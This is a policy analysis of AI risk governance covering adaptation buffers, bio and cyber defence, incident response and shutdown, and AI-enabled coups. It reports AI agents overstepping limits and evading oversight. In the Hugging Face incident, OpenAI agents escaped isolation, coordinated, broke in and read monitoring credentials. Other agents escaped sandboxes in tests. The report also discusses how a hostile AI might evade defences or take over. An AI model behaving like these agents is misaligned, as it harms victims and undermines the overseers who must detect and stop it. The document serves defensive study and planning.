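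Critics also doubt that governments have enough experts. The EU has appointed a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent specialists, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But Uuk describes an open letter warning that the AI Act's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and calling for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that a small government team can find serious flaws. Approving every frontier model would take many more such teams, so a shortage of experts is a stronger objection to licensing than to incident reports or audits.

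A company can publish a plan, run every test in it and pass an audit while its models remain dangerous, if nobody checks whether the tests are good enough. Auditors could reduce this risk by adding tests the developer hasn't seen and by checking repairs themselves, which METR and Redwood had not done at OpenAI.

### Abilities that appear after training

Even a good test before release can miss what a model will later be able to do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe in *Position* several ways to make an AI system more capable without training a better model. Users can give it more computing power while it works on an answer. In one experiment, a method for combining a model's attempts let a small open-weight model perform about as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. Programmers can also connect a model to tools. Google's Big Sleep, which gave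 a model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw. Governments can add secret data or special equipment that the developer never had.

Rules that apply only above a compute threshold may miss models as capable as those they cover. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first. California's revenue test focuses oversight on large companies and would miss a small one that built a dangerous system.

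Goemans and colleagues want regulators to keep model-level rules and add others. Developers would estimate what a user with given resources could achieve, and keep monitoring after release. Other rules would apply to companies that build systems on top of models, to AI agents, and to the cloud services that run them. A cloud provider, for example, might notice a customer using enormous amounts of computing power for attacks. But a person who downloads an open-weight model and improves it at home would escape nearly all of these rules, which is one reason Goemans and colleagues consider societal resilience a necessary complement to regulation.

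## Can defences against biological and cyber attack keep pace with AI?

People can prepare for dangerous AI capabilities without controlling who has them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues call this "adaptation". They assume a capability has spread and ask how society could reduce the harm, much as a country builds flood defences as well as cutting its carbon emissions.

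Their framework sorts measures by when they take effect. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a power grid. "Avoidance" makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements that help police find and prosecute the attackers. "Defence" stops the attempt from succeeding, for example because engineers have already repaired the flaw the attackers meant to use. "Remedy" limits the damage once the power fails, as backup generators do in hospitals. In the chain of four factors, avoidance lowers the chance that someone turns AI against people, defence lowers the chance that protections fail, and remedy lowers the chance that society does not recover.

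Adaptation is also continuous. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which people (1) identify and assess the risks, (2) find and compare possible responses, and (3) carry out the best ones and measure whether they work, before starting again.

The third step can be very slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after doctors understood its dangers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the same authors, gives the more encouraging example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept rising. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped, but cars had been on the roads for more than 70 years before deaths began to fall.

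### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Restricting models becomes harder as they become cheaper to build, so adaptation matters more. OpenAI spent an estimated $4.6 million or more on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says she thinks governments can realistically keep track of the frontier, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres. But helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, and the cost of reaching it keeps falling until a gaming computer is enough. Controlling that capability indefinitely would mean watching more and more people. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear weapons are easier to control because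 making one takes enriched uranium.

Toner would instead have people prepare defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. The best available measure of this buffer is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January across many kinds of task.

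The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

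Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag in cyber skills at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch's figures suggest that cyber skills spread more slowly than other abilities, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests the opposite, as it found the model about four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the buffer for cyber attacks, but the tests differ too much to show whether it is still shrinking.

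The true buffer could be shorter. If someone stole a closed model's parameters, the buffer would end that day. Attackers can also misuse closed models. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. Goemans and colleagues also note that DeepSeek's open-weight V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on some tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

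Developers can give defenders more time by delaying a model's general release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first, and Z.ai spent two weeks on safety checks with security partners before it published GLM-5.3's parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Good forecasts also help because they let defenders start work before a capability exists. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure software because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws.

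None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its own figures to other fields. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens.

### How much does AI help a novice in the laboratory?

The best evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial in mid-2025, which *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes as the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. Participants then attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

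Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The leading models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so the result suggests that such tests are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory with AI.

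With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% range for AI's effect from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so AI might have nearly doubled the success rate. The models it tested are also out of date, since the best systems of 2026 can complete much longer tasks than those of mid-2025. Newer models could help novices a lot if the novices in the trial failed because they asked the wrong questions or didn't notice their mistakes, but may not help much if they failed mainly for lack of manual skill. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills.

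### Stopping an engineered disease

Defenders have five main ways to prevent or contain an outbreak, and all of them would help against natural diseases too.

| Measure | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Free software exists; checking suspicious customers takes staff time | Many large suppliers screen, but often voluntarily |
| Early detection by sequencing | Rises steeply with how rare a virus it must find | Small programmes at airports and sewage works |
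| Cleaner indoor air | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars for a far-ultraviolet lamp | On sale, but rare in buildings |
| Protective equipment | About $20 to $50 for a reusable respirator | Ready now, if governments stockpile it |
| Rapid vaccines and drugs | Billions of dollars for research and spare factories | Fast for some familiar viruses, unproven for others |

**DNA synthesis screening.** Some companies make DNA to order. Screening software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and staff check who the customer is. In a 2024 test, Rey Edison and colleagues at MIT used simple tricks to disguise pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. AI can also redesign a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs, but that after an upgrade it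 caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Even then, if each design had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who ordered 23 different designs would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.97²³). Suppliers therefore need to investigate rejected orders and warn each other about them.

Ordinary tests look for a particular germ, but laboratories can also try to detect outbreaks early by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample and looking for anything suspicious. If one fragment in 100 million comes from a new virus, reading a billion fragments will turn up about ten. When infections double every three days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner will have infected only a sixteenth as many people. An American programme that tested arriving air passengers found one version of the Omicron variant about six weeks before anyone else in the country reported it,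 although the scientists already knew how to look for the coronavirus. Early detection also helps only if people act on the warning.

Filters and ventilation remove airborne germs, and ultraviolet light kills them. Far-ultraviolet light, at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely penetrates skin or eyes, so the lamps can run while people are in the room. Ewan Eadie and colleagues found in 2022 that it cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%, equivalent to replacing the air 184 times an hour. Hospital isolation rooms typically have 12 air changes an hour. The lamps also produce some ozone, so the rooms need ventilation to remove it.

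It is much less clear how much such lamps reduce illness. A randomised trial in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, used an older kind of ultraviolet lamp in shared areas. The lamps did not significantly reduce respiratory infections on the trial's main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested a fall of about 12%. Residents can still infect each other in rooms without lamps, so it is hard to predict from a few installations what would happen if most buildings had them.

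**Protective equipment.** A well-fitting N95 mask filters out at least 95% of fine particles, and a reusable respirator can last for months. At $30 each, respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. The main difficulty is getting people to wear them. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic coronavirus infections fell by about 9%. The trial used cloth and surgical masks, so it is weak evidence of how well respirators would protect workers who wore them all day.

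Moderna gave its coronavirus vaccine to the first volunteer about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise a vaccine until eleven months after publication. AI may design a vaccine in hours, but people still have to test, make and deliver it. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that having vaccines within 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths. But in 100 days, an infection that kept doubling every three days would double 33 times, enough to turn one case into more than eight billion. Real epidemics slow down before that, but defenders would still need masks and clean air to keep essential services running until vaccines arrived.

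Respirators and germicidal lamps should hold up best as AI improves, because they work without anyone identifying the germ. Screening software needs updates as AI finds new designs, and most vaccines work against only a few related germs. But fitting lamps in millions of buildings would take years, far longer than any plausible buffer. Governments would therefore have to start before they knew whether AI could help a novice make a virus.

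### Finding software flaws before attackers do

The evidence is much better for cyber defence, because AI already does a lot of the work. Early in 2026, Mozilla began using Anthropic's models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mythos Preview then found another 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

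Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) reports that Mozilla gave an AI model one file at a time on an isolated machine and told it to keep looking for flaws until a separate program confirmed that it had caused a dangerous error. The method produced fewer than 15 false alarms. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old, and more than 100 people contributed code for the fixes. Mozilla had previously changed part of Firefox's design to block a known method of attack, and the model tried that method repeatedly without success.

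Mozilla concluded that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools missed. If AI can find every kind of flaw that people can, Mozilla can remove the flaws first.

The strength of this argument depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defender fixes 90. An attacker who searches just as thoroughly but independently would find about nine of the remaining ten. If both use similar models, they will probably miss the same flaws, and the attacker may find nothing. Anthropic's records show some sign of overlap, as about 1,650 of the 7,349 listed findings were duplicates.

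But a better model can find flaws that the last one missed. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work. It found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Defenders therefore need early access to each new generation of models. OpenAI provides this by limiting GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers at first, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives security teams access to its strongest models.

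The programme has found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic's public records marked only 217 as fixed. These records leave out some repairs, since Mozilla alone made 271, and VulnCheck sells security services of its own. Still, Anthropic had marked only 15 more as fixed since September. VulnCheck knows of attackers using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, so the findings have not yet led to a wave of attacks.

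People are the main bottleneck. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

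Organisations with paid staff do better at patching. Customers of Claude Security, a commercial service, patched 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Their flaws may have been easier to fix, but the contrast suggests that paying maintainers of shared software, or giving them AI that can write and test repairs, would now do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

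### How far can AI carry an attack?

An attacker also has to get from one flaw to something valuable. AISI tests whether AI models can do this on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, and in each it can process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

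GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. The strongest closed models can go much further. HotHardware reports that in the spring, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's attack simulations. An attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so an attacker with $10,000 could make more than 200. DeepSeek's weaker V4-Pro costs $1.19 per attempt.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is trying to stop it, and it faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's results therefore show that AI can take over a poorly defended network, but not that it could do the same to a major bank.

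### When a repair helps the attacker

Fixing a flaw can reveal it to attackers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that the company normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after fixing them. But Firefox's code is public, so anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong. This used to take a skilled person weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports a test in which Mythos Preview received 18 Firefox fixes and turned eight of them into working attacks in about 12 hours. The first attack was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped that fix to users.

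An open-weight model can now do this too. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the public changes to Firefox's code and asked it to attack the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six releases Epoch tried, for about $1,000 each. Once a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian press report, the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack.

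That is too fast for weekly updates. If Mozilla publishes fixes evenly through the week, users wait an average of three and a half days for the next release, so attackers have a working attack for roughly two to three days before then. Mozilla could shorten this period by shipping important fixes as soon as they become public.

The same experiment includes some good news for defenders. Every attack relied on one unpublished flaw that let the model escape Firefox's "sandbox", the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it, so an attacker would now need to find another. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome in the same way and failed. A better model might succeed, but the failed attempt had already cost at least a hundred times as much as an attack on Firefox.

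Most software gets updates far more slowly than a browser. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England two months after Microsoft released a patch. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the objection that hospitals cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

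### Can defence win?

Mozilla's claim is plausible for Firefox and Chrome. Their makers have skilled staff and early access to AI, and can update users' computers directly. A buffer of four to seven months is long enough if they repair flaws within days and get every new generation of models before attackers do.

Attackers have the advantage where defenders cannot make or install repairs quickly. The operator of a power station, for example, may have to wait months for a chance to shut it down and install an update. When the security company Dragos tested an AI model on a mock power plant with almost no instructions, the model found two unknown flaws in software for the devices that protect electrical equipment. Anthropic's models also found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer still has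 to pass the fix on to its customers, and some devices may never get it.

Attackers also gain when defenders can't use the best tools. Restricting a model such as GPT-6 Cyber keeps it from criminals, but a small hospital may not be approved to use it either. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Governments could reduce this problem by paying trusted security teams to run restricted models for hospitals and water companies.

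Biological attackers have a larger advantage than cyber attackers. Nobody can protect millions of people overnight the way a software company can patch millions of computers. The attacker also chooses the pathogen and the time, and a disease can spread from a single release. For now, the difficulty of making and releasing a pathogen probably protects people more than any defence they have built. If AI removes that difficulty, five months will be far too short to build the missing defences.

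### Would any of this stop a superintelligence?

Toner is "much less sanguine" about adaptation when the danger is the AI itself. Her argument for adaptation buffers depends on defenders having a stronger model than the attackers, or at least having it first. If a frontier model turned against people, the strongest model would be the attacker, and there would be no buffer. People might also be unable to trust the models they use for defence. In OpenAI's tests, for example, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined flaws to escape from isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI has fixed the flaws it found, but a more capable model could find others before its developer did.

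A superintelligence might also avoid the defences. It could persuade people to help it, earn money and buy what it needed, or invent a weapon that nobody had prepared for. Bernardi and colleagues include loss of control among their examples, but concentrate on institutions that gradually hand over decisions to AI. The measures they suggest, such as human approval of important decisions and protection for whistleblowers, would do little against a system that was already attacking.

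Physical defences can work even against a clever attacker. A respirator filters particles from the air regardless of who designed the virus. The first AI system to attack people may be only slightly more capable than humans, and it would have fewer options if hospitals had secure networks and laboratories refused suspicious orders. Stronger defences could delay such a system or force it to take steps that people would notice. But a delay helps only if people can then shut the system down and recover from the damage.

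## What can be done once an AI system is out of control?

To stop a runaway system, someone has to notice it, have the authority to act and know what to switch off. People then have to remove every copy before switching anything back on, and keep society supplied in the meantime.

| Step | Who has to act | What they lack today |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers, cloud companies and whoever is under attack | A routine way to compare alarms across companies |
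| Decision | The developer's senior staff, then ministers or a president | Agreed triggers, and clear authority over several companies at once |
| Containment | Operators of data centres and networks, often in several countries | Rehearsed shutdowns and agreements with foreign governments |
| Removing the AI | Security teams and equipment makers | A test that shows no copies remain |
| Recovery | Governments, utilities, hospitals and food suppliers | Proven plans and stocks for a national shutdown |

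Mengesha points out that no single company or government body has authority over everyone who would have to respond. Other dangerous industries settle such matters in advance. Nuclear regulators, for example, rate accidents on a common seven-level scale, so officials in other countries can quickly tell how serious an accident is. No such scale is in general use for AI.

### How OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident

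The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of the first steps. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged messages during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had warnings weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service, so they shut the service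 down and made repairs. But the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise that the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, Hugging Face detected them itself, with AI that sorts its security alerts, and ended the attack two days later. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

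OpenAI's next alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, more than eight days after the break-in began. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. On 20 July OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the attackers and told Hugging Face, and it told the public a day later. On 25 July it stopped all work with the main model involved, and on 29 July it shut down a related version that it had missed.

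OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company ran this check after it knew what to look for. An alert also isn't enough. Staff received one in June and let the test continue, and in the September escape the alarm came within minutes but the run went on for hours. Detection had improved much more than the speed of the response. OpenAI is now working on rules that state which behaviour requires which response and who may order a shutdown, and on software that ends a test if the staff on call don't answer.

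Outsiders can't confirm most of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but their agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records, and they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents and whether the developer's repairs address those causes, work that could take weeks or months.

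Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It therefore used the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped it do days of work in hours. It advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

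OpenAI could stop the agents once it decided to, because they ran on its own computers. An AI that had copied itself to other companies' machines would be much harder to stop.

### Cutting off a system that has spread

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three levels of containment. The lowest affects no more than one data centre. At the middle level, authorities shut down groups of data centres, parts of the internet or fleets of robots. At the highest, they cut off electricity and shut down factories, which could endanger billions of people who depend on them for food, water and medical care.

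Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow. American stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, which pause trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7%. A false alarm does little harm because people can soon restart the system. If an AI is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials escalate one step at a time and keep each measure in place until they confirm the threat is gone.

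Responders may not know which kind of emergency they face. The agents that attacked Hugging Face deliberately evaded controls, but they were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell these emergencies apart. Escalating the response step by step also gives a fast system time to spread.

It is unclear who could order a shutdown across several companies. In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but no court has decided whether that power covers a runaway AI. The US government would also need help to shut down data centres abroad. It could send China a request through the new incident channel, but the channel doesn't oblige China to agree.

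People then have to find and remove the AI, because any surviving copy could start running again once the networks are reconnected. Researchers have suggested using another AI to do this, but Gruetzemacher warns that the second AI might need as much freedom as the first. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would be much safer, but enormously expensive. With either method, officials will be under pressure to reconnect everything before they are sure the AI is gone.

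### Would leaders dare to order a shutdown?

Gruetzemacher mainly argues that leaders are more likely to order drastic measures if they know society can withstand them. Stored food and backup systems would therefore reduce the danger even before anyone used them.

Suppose a shutdown costs $100 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The shutdown is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10%. If preparation halves its cost, the threshold falls to 5%. When human survival is at stake, even a very small chance would justify the cost. But a leader might still hesitate, because the harm from the shutdown would be certain and voters might never believe in the disaster it prevented.

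Gruetzemacher suggests setting the trigger for each level at roughly the damage that the shutdown itself would do. Officials should act when they expect an AI to do that much damage, because if they wait until it already has, they may be too late to stop one that spreads quickly.

Leaders would have to weigh the harm of shutting down cloud services. In a week without them, many shops could not take card payments or reorder stock, and many hospitals would lose access to patient records. Power stations and waterworks mostly run on local controls, so they would probably keep working at first, but repair crews might lose the software they use to plan jobs and order parts.

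Smaller failures suggest how quickly the disruption would spread. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, yet Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next five days. In June 2025 United Natural Foods, a large American grocery distributor, took its network offline to contain an intruder. Some shops had empty shelves within days, and the company estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million.

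Lloyd's of London and the modelling company AIR estimated in *Cloud Down* (2018) that losing one leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost American businesses $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion. A government trying to stop an AI that moves between providers might have to shut down all of them, leaving customers with no alternative. The American economy produces about $600 billion of goods and services a week, so losing a fifth of that would cost about $120 billion. Printed patient records, cash and telephone orders would reduce the loss considerably, and organisations could practise using them now.

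Nobody has ever ordered a shutdown like this, so there is little direct evidence for Gruetzemacher's argument, but a smaller case supports part of it. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Staff shut the pipeline down within about an hour of discovering the attack, even though the region was poorly prepared, and thousands of petrol stations later ran out of fuel. The company paid the criminals $4.4 million the next day, hoping to restart sooner. The lack of preparation made the shutdown hard to sustain. If an AI could recover when people reconnected too early, preparation might help more by letting people sustain a shutdown than by helping them start one.

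### Are these measures as practical as they sound?

Gruetzemacher calls resilience measures "politically tractable and immediately actionable", unlike a pause in AI development or a solution to alignment. This is fair for circuit breakers inside a company, food stocks and paper records, which don't require rivals to agree.

Other measures in the paper are far more ambitious. Gruetzemacher wants robots to have built-in hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive permission from equipment that people control. Large power stations would have physical off switches that no hacker could disable. Manufacturers around the world would have to redesign their products, and an AI could use the machines of any country that refused. Gruetzemacher concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage such an effort and that preparing to escalate against a hostile AI would be politically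 difficult, and gives no cost estimates.

Even the easier measures have attracted little support. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Mengesha's explanation is that everyone benefits from preparation but only a few organisations pay for it. Governments could overcome this by paying for preparation themselves or requiring it of every large company.

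### Food, supplies and radios

A longer loss of electricity would threaten harvests, because modern farms need fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024) that after a worldwide collapse of infrastructure, yields of major crops would fall by 15% to 37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks of these supplies. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal.

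These poor harvests need not mean mass starvation. Emily Cassidy and colleagues found in 2013 that people eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops directly, while most of the rest goes to animals and fuel. Even the worst of these harvests would leave 52% of the calories, nearly as much as people now eat directly. Moving grain to cities without normal fuel supplies would be harder. In the Second World War, Europeans ran hundreds of thousands of vehicles on gas made from wood, and engineers could prepare designs to do this again.

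Planning for such emergencies looks cheap. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce estimated in 2016 that planning and research on emergency foods would cost at most $400 per life saved. They assumed a 1% chance each year of losing a tenth of the world's food, and about 500 million deaths if that happened. If 50 million people died instead, the cost per life would be about ten times as high, which is similar to what the best health charities spend to save a life. But their estimate covers disasters such as volcanic eruptions, in which factories and roads still work, so it may be too optimistic for a collapse of infrastructure.

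Stored food gives people time to adapt. The European Commission advises households to keep 72 hours of supplies, which wouldn't last through a week-long shutdown. At roughly $1 per person per day for rice, beans and oil, a month's food for 340 million Americans would cost about $10 billion, plus storage. Water and medicines are harder to store, and many patients can't get more than a month or two of their prescriptions at a time.

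Emergency teams also need ways to communicate that don't depend on the networks they are shutting down. When Facebook accidentally disconnected itself from the internet for about six hours in 2021, the failure also disabled many of the tools its engineers needed to fix it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained working credentials for its internal messaging system, so a more capable AI might read the responders' plans. The United States has 77 radio stations with backup power that together can reach more than 90% of the population, but they only broadcast. Hospitals, power companies and local officials would also need two-way radios and printed instructions.

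### Who would survive in a refuge?

A refuge is a place where a small group could live cut off from the rest of the world and later help rebuild it. It would be most useful against an engineered disease, because isolation protects people even without a vaccine. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. Such countries would mainly need plans to close their borders quickly and manage without imports.

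Purpose-built refuges are more expensive and less certain to work. Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, cost at least $150 million and housed eight people for two years from 1991, but its managers had to pump in oxygen. Nick Beckstead argued in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) that refuges would matter only in the narrow range of disasters that kill nearly everyone outside but spare the refuge and leave a world its occupants could rebuild. Submarines, government bunkers and remote communities already offer some of this protection.

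### Is preparation pointless, or even harmful?

Krueger (2026) writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and calls for an international ban on more powerful AI. He is right about a disaster in which a superintelligence is trying to kill everyone, because it could search for the refuges or wait for the grain to run out. But people would still need food and radios if a shutdown succeeded, or if someone used AI to release a virus.

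If 70% of the danger comes from disasters that no preparation could help people survive, preparation that halved the other 30% would reduce the total danger by 15%. That limit is a good reason not to depend on stores and refuges, but the reduction would still be a bargain at some tens of billions of dollars.

Gruetzemacher hopes that preparation would also deter a hostile AI by making a takeover less likely to succeed. This would work only on a system that could wait without losing its chance. As Gruetzemacher acknowledges, one that expected to be replaced soon might take the risk anyway.

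Preparation could also make people careless. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat belt laws saved lives, and they found no clear sign of the riskier driving that economists had feared. That finding may not apply to AI developers, who, like banks that expect a rescue, keep the profits while others bear much of the damage. Governments could reduce the temptation to be careless by making developers pay for the preparations, with higher charges for those whose systems escape more often.

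The power to switch off networks is itself dangerous. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, conflicts or elections. A government that had rehearsed a national shutdown could impose one more easily, and might claim that an AI was loose as a pretext for silencing its opponents. Legislators could require officials to show a court their evidence within days, and make any shutdown order expire unless the court renewed it.

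## How can people and institutions keep their power?

A court can strike down a government's shutdown order, but the ruling matters only if officials and police obey it. Most limits on power depend on this kind of cooperation. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the parliament held back, and 190 legislators got inside and voted within hours to end martial law. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day.

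An AI that always obeyed its owner would not have held back. Großmann also cites research arguing that alignment methods can be used for censorship and manipulation. Obedient AI could help a small group take power from other people, or it could cause people to lose power gradually without anyone planning it.

### Could a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace most of the people a coup needs, including soldiers, hackers, planners and civil servants. They expect only a few organisations to control the best AI, because few can afford to build it, and one could pull far ahead if AI speeds up its research. Whoever controls the AI may also be able to decide whom it obeys. If all of this is true, a handful of people could take over even an old democracy.

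The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. As a rough calculation, suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of exposing the plot. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If AI reduces the number needed to 20, the chance rises to about 82%.

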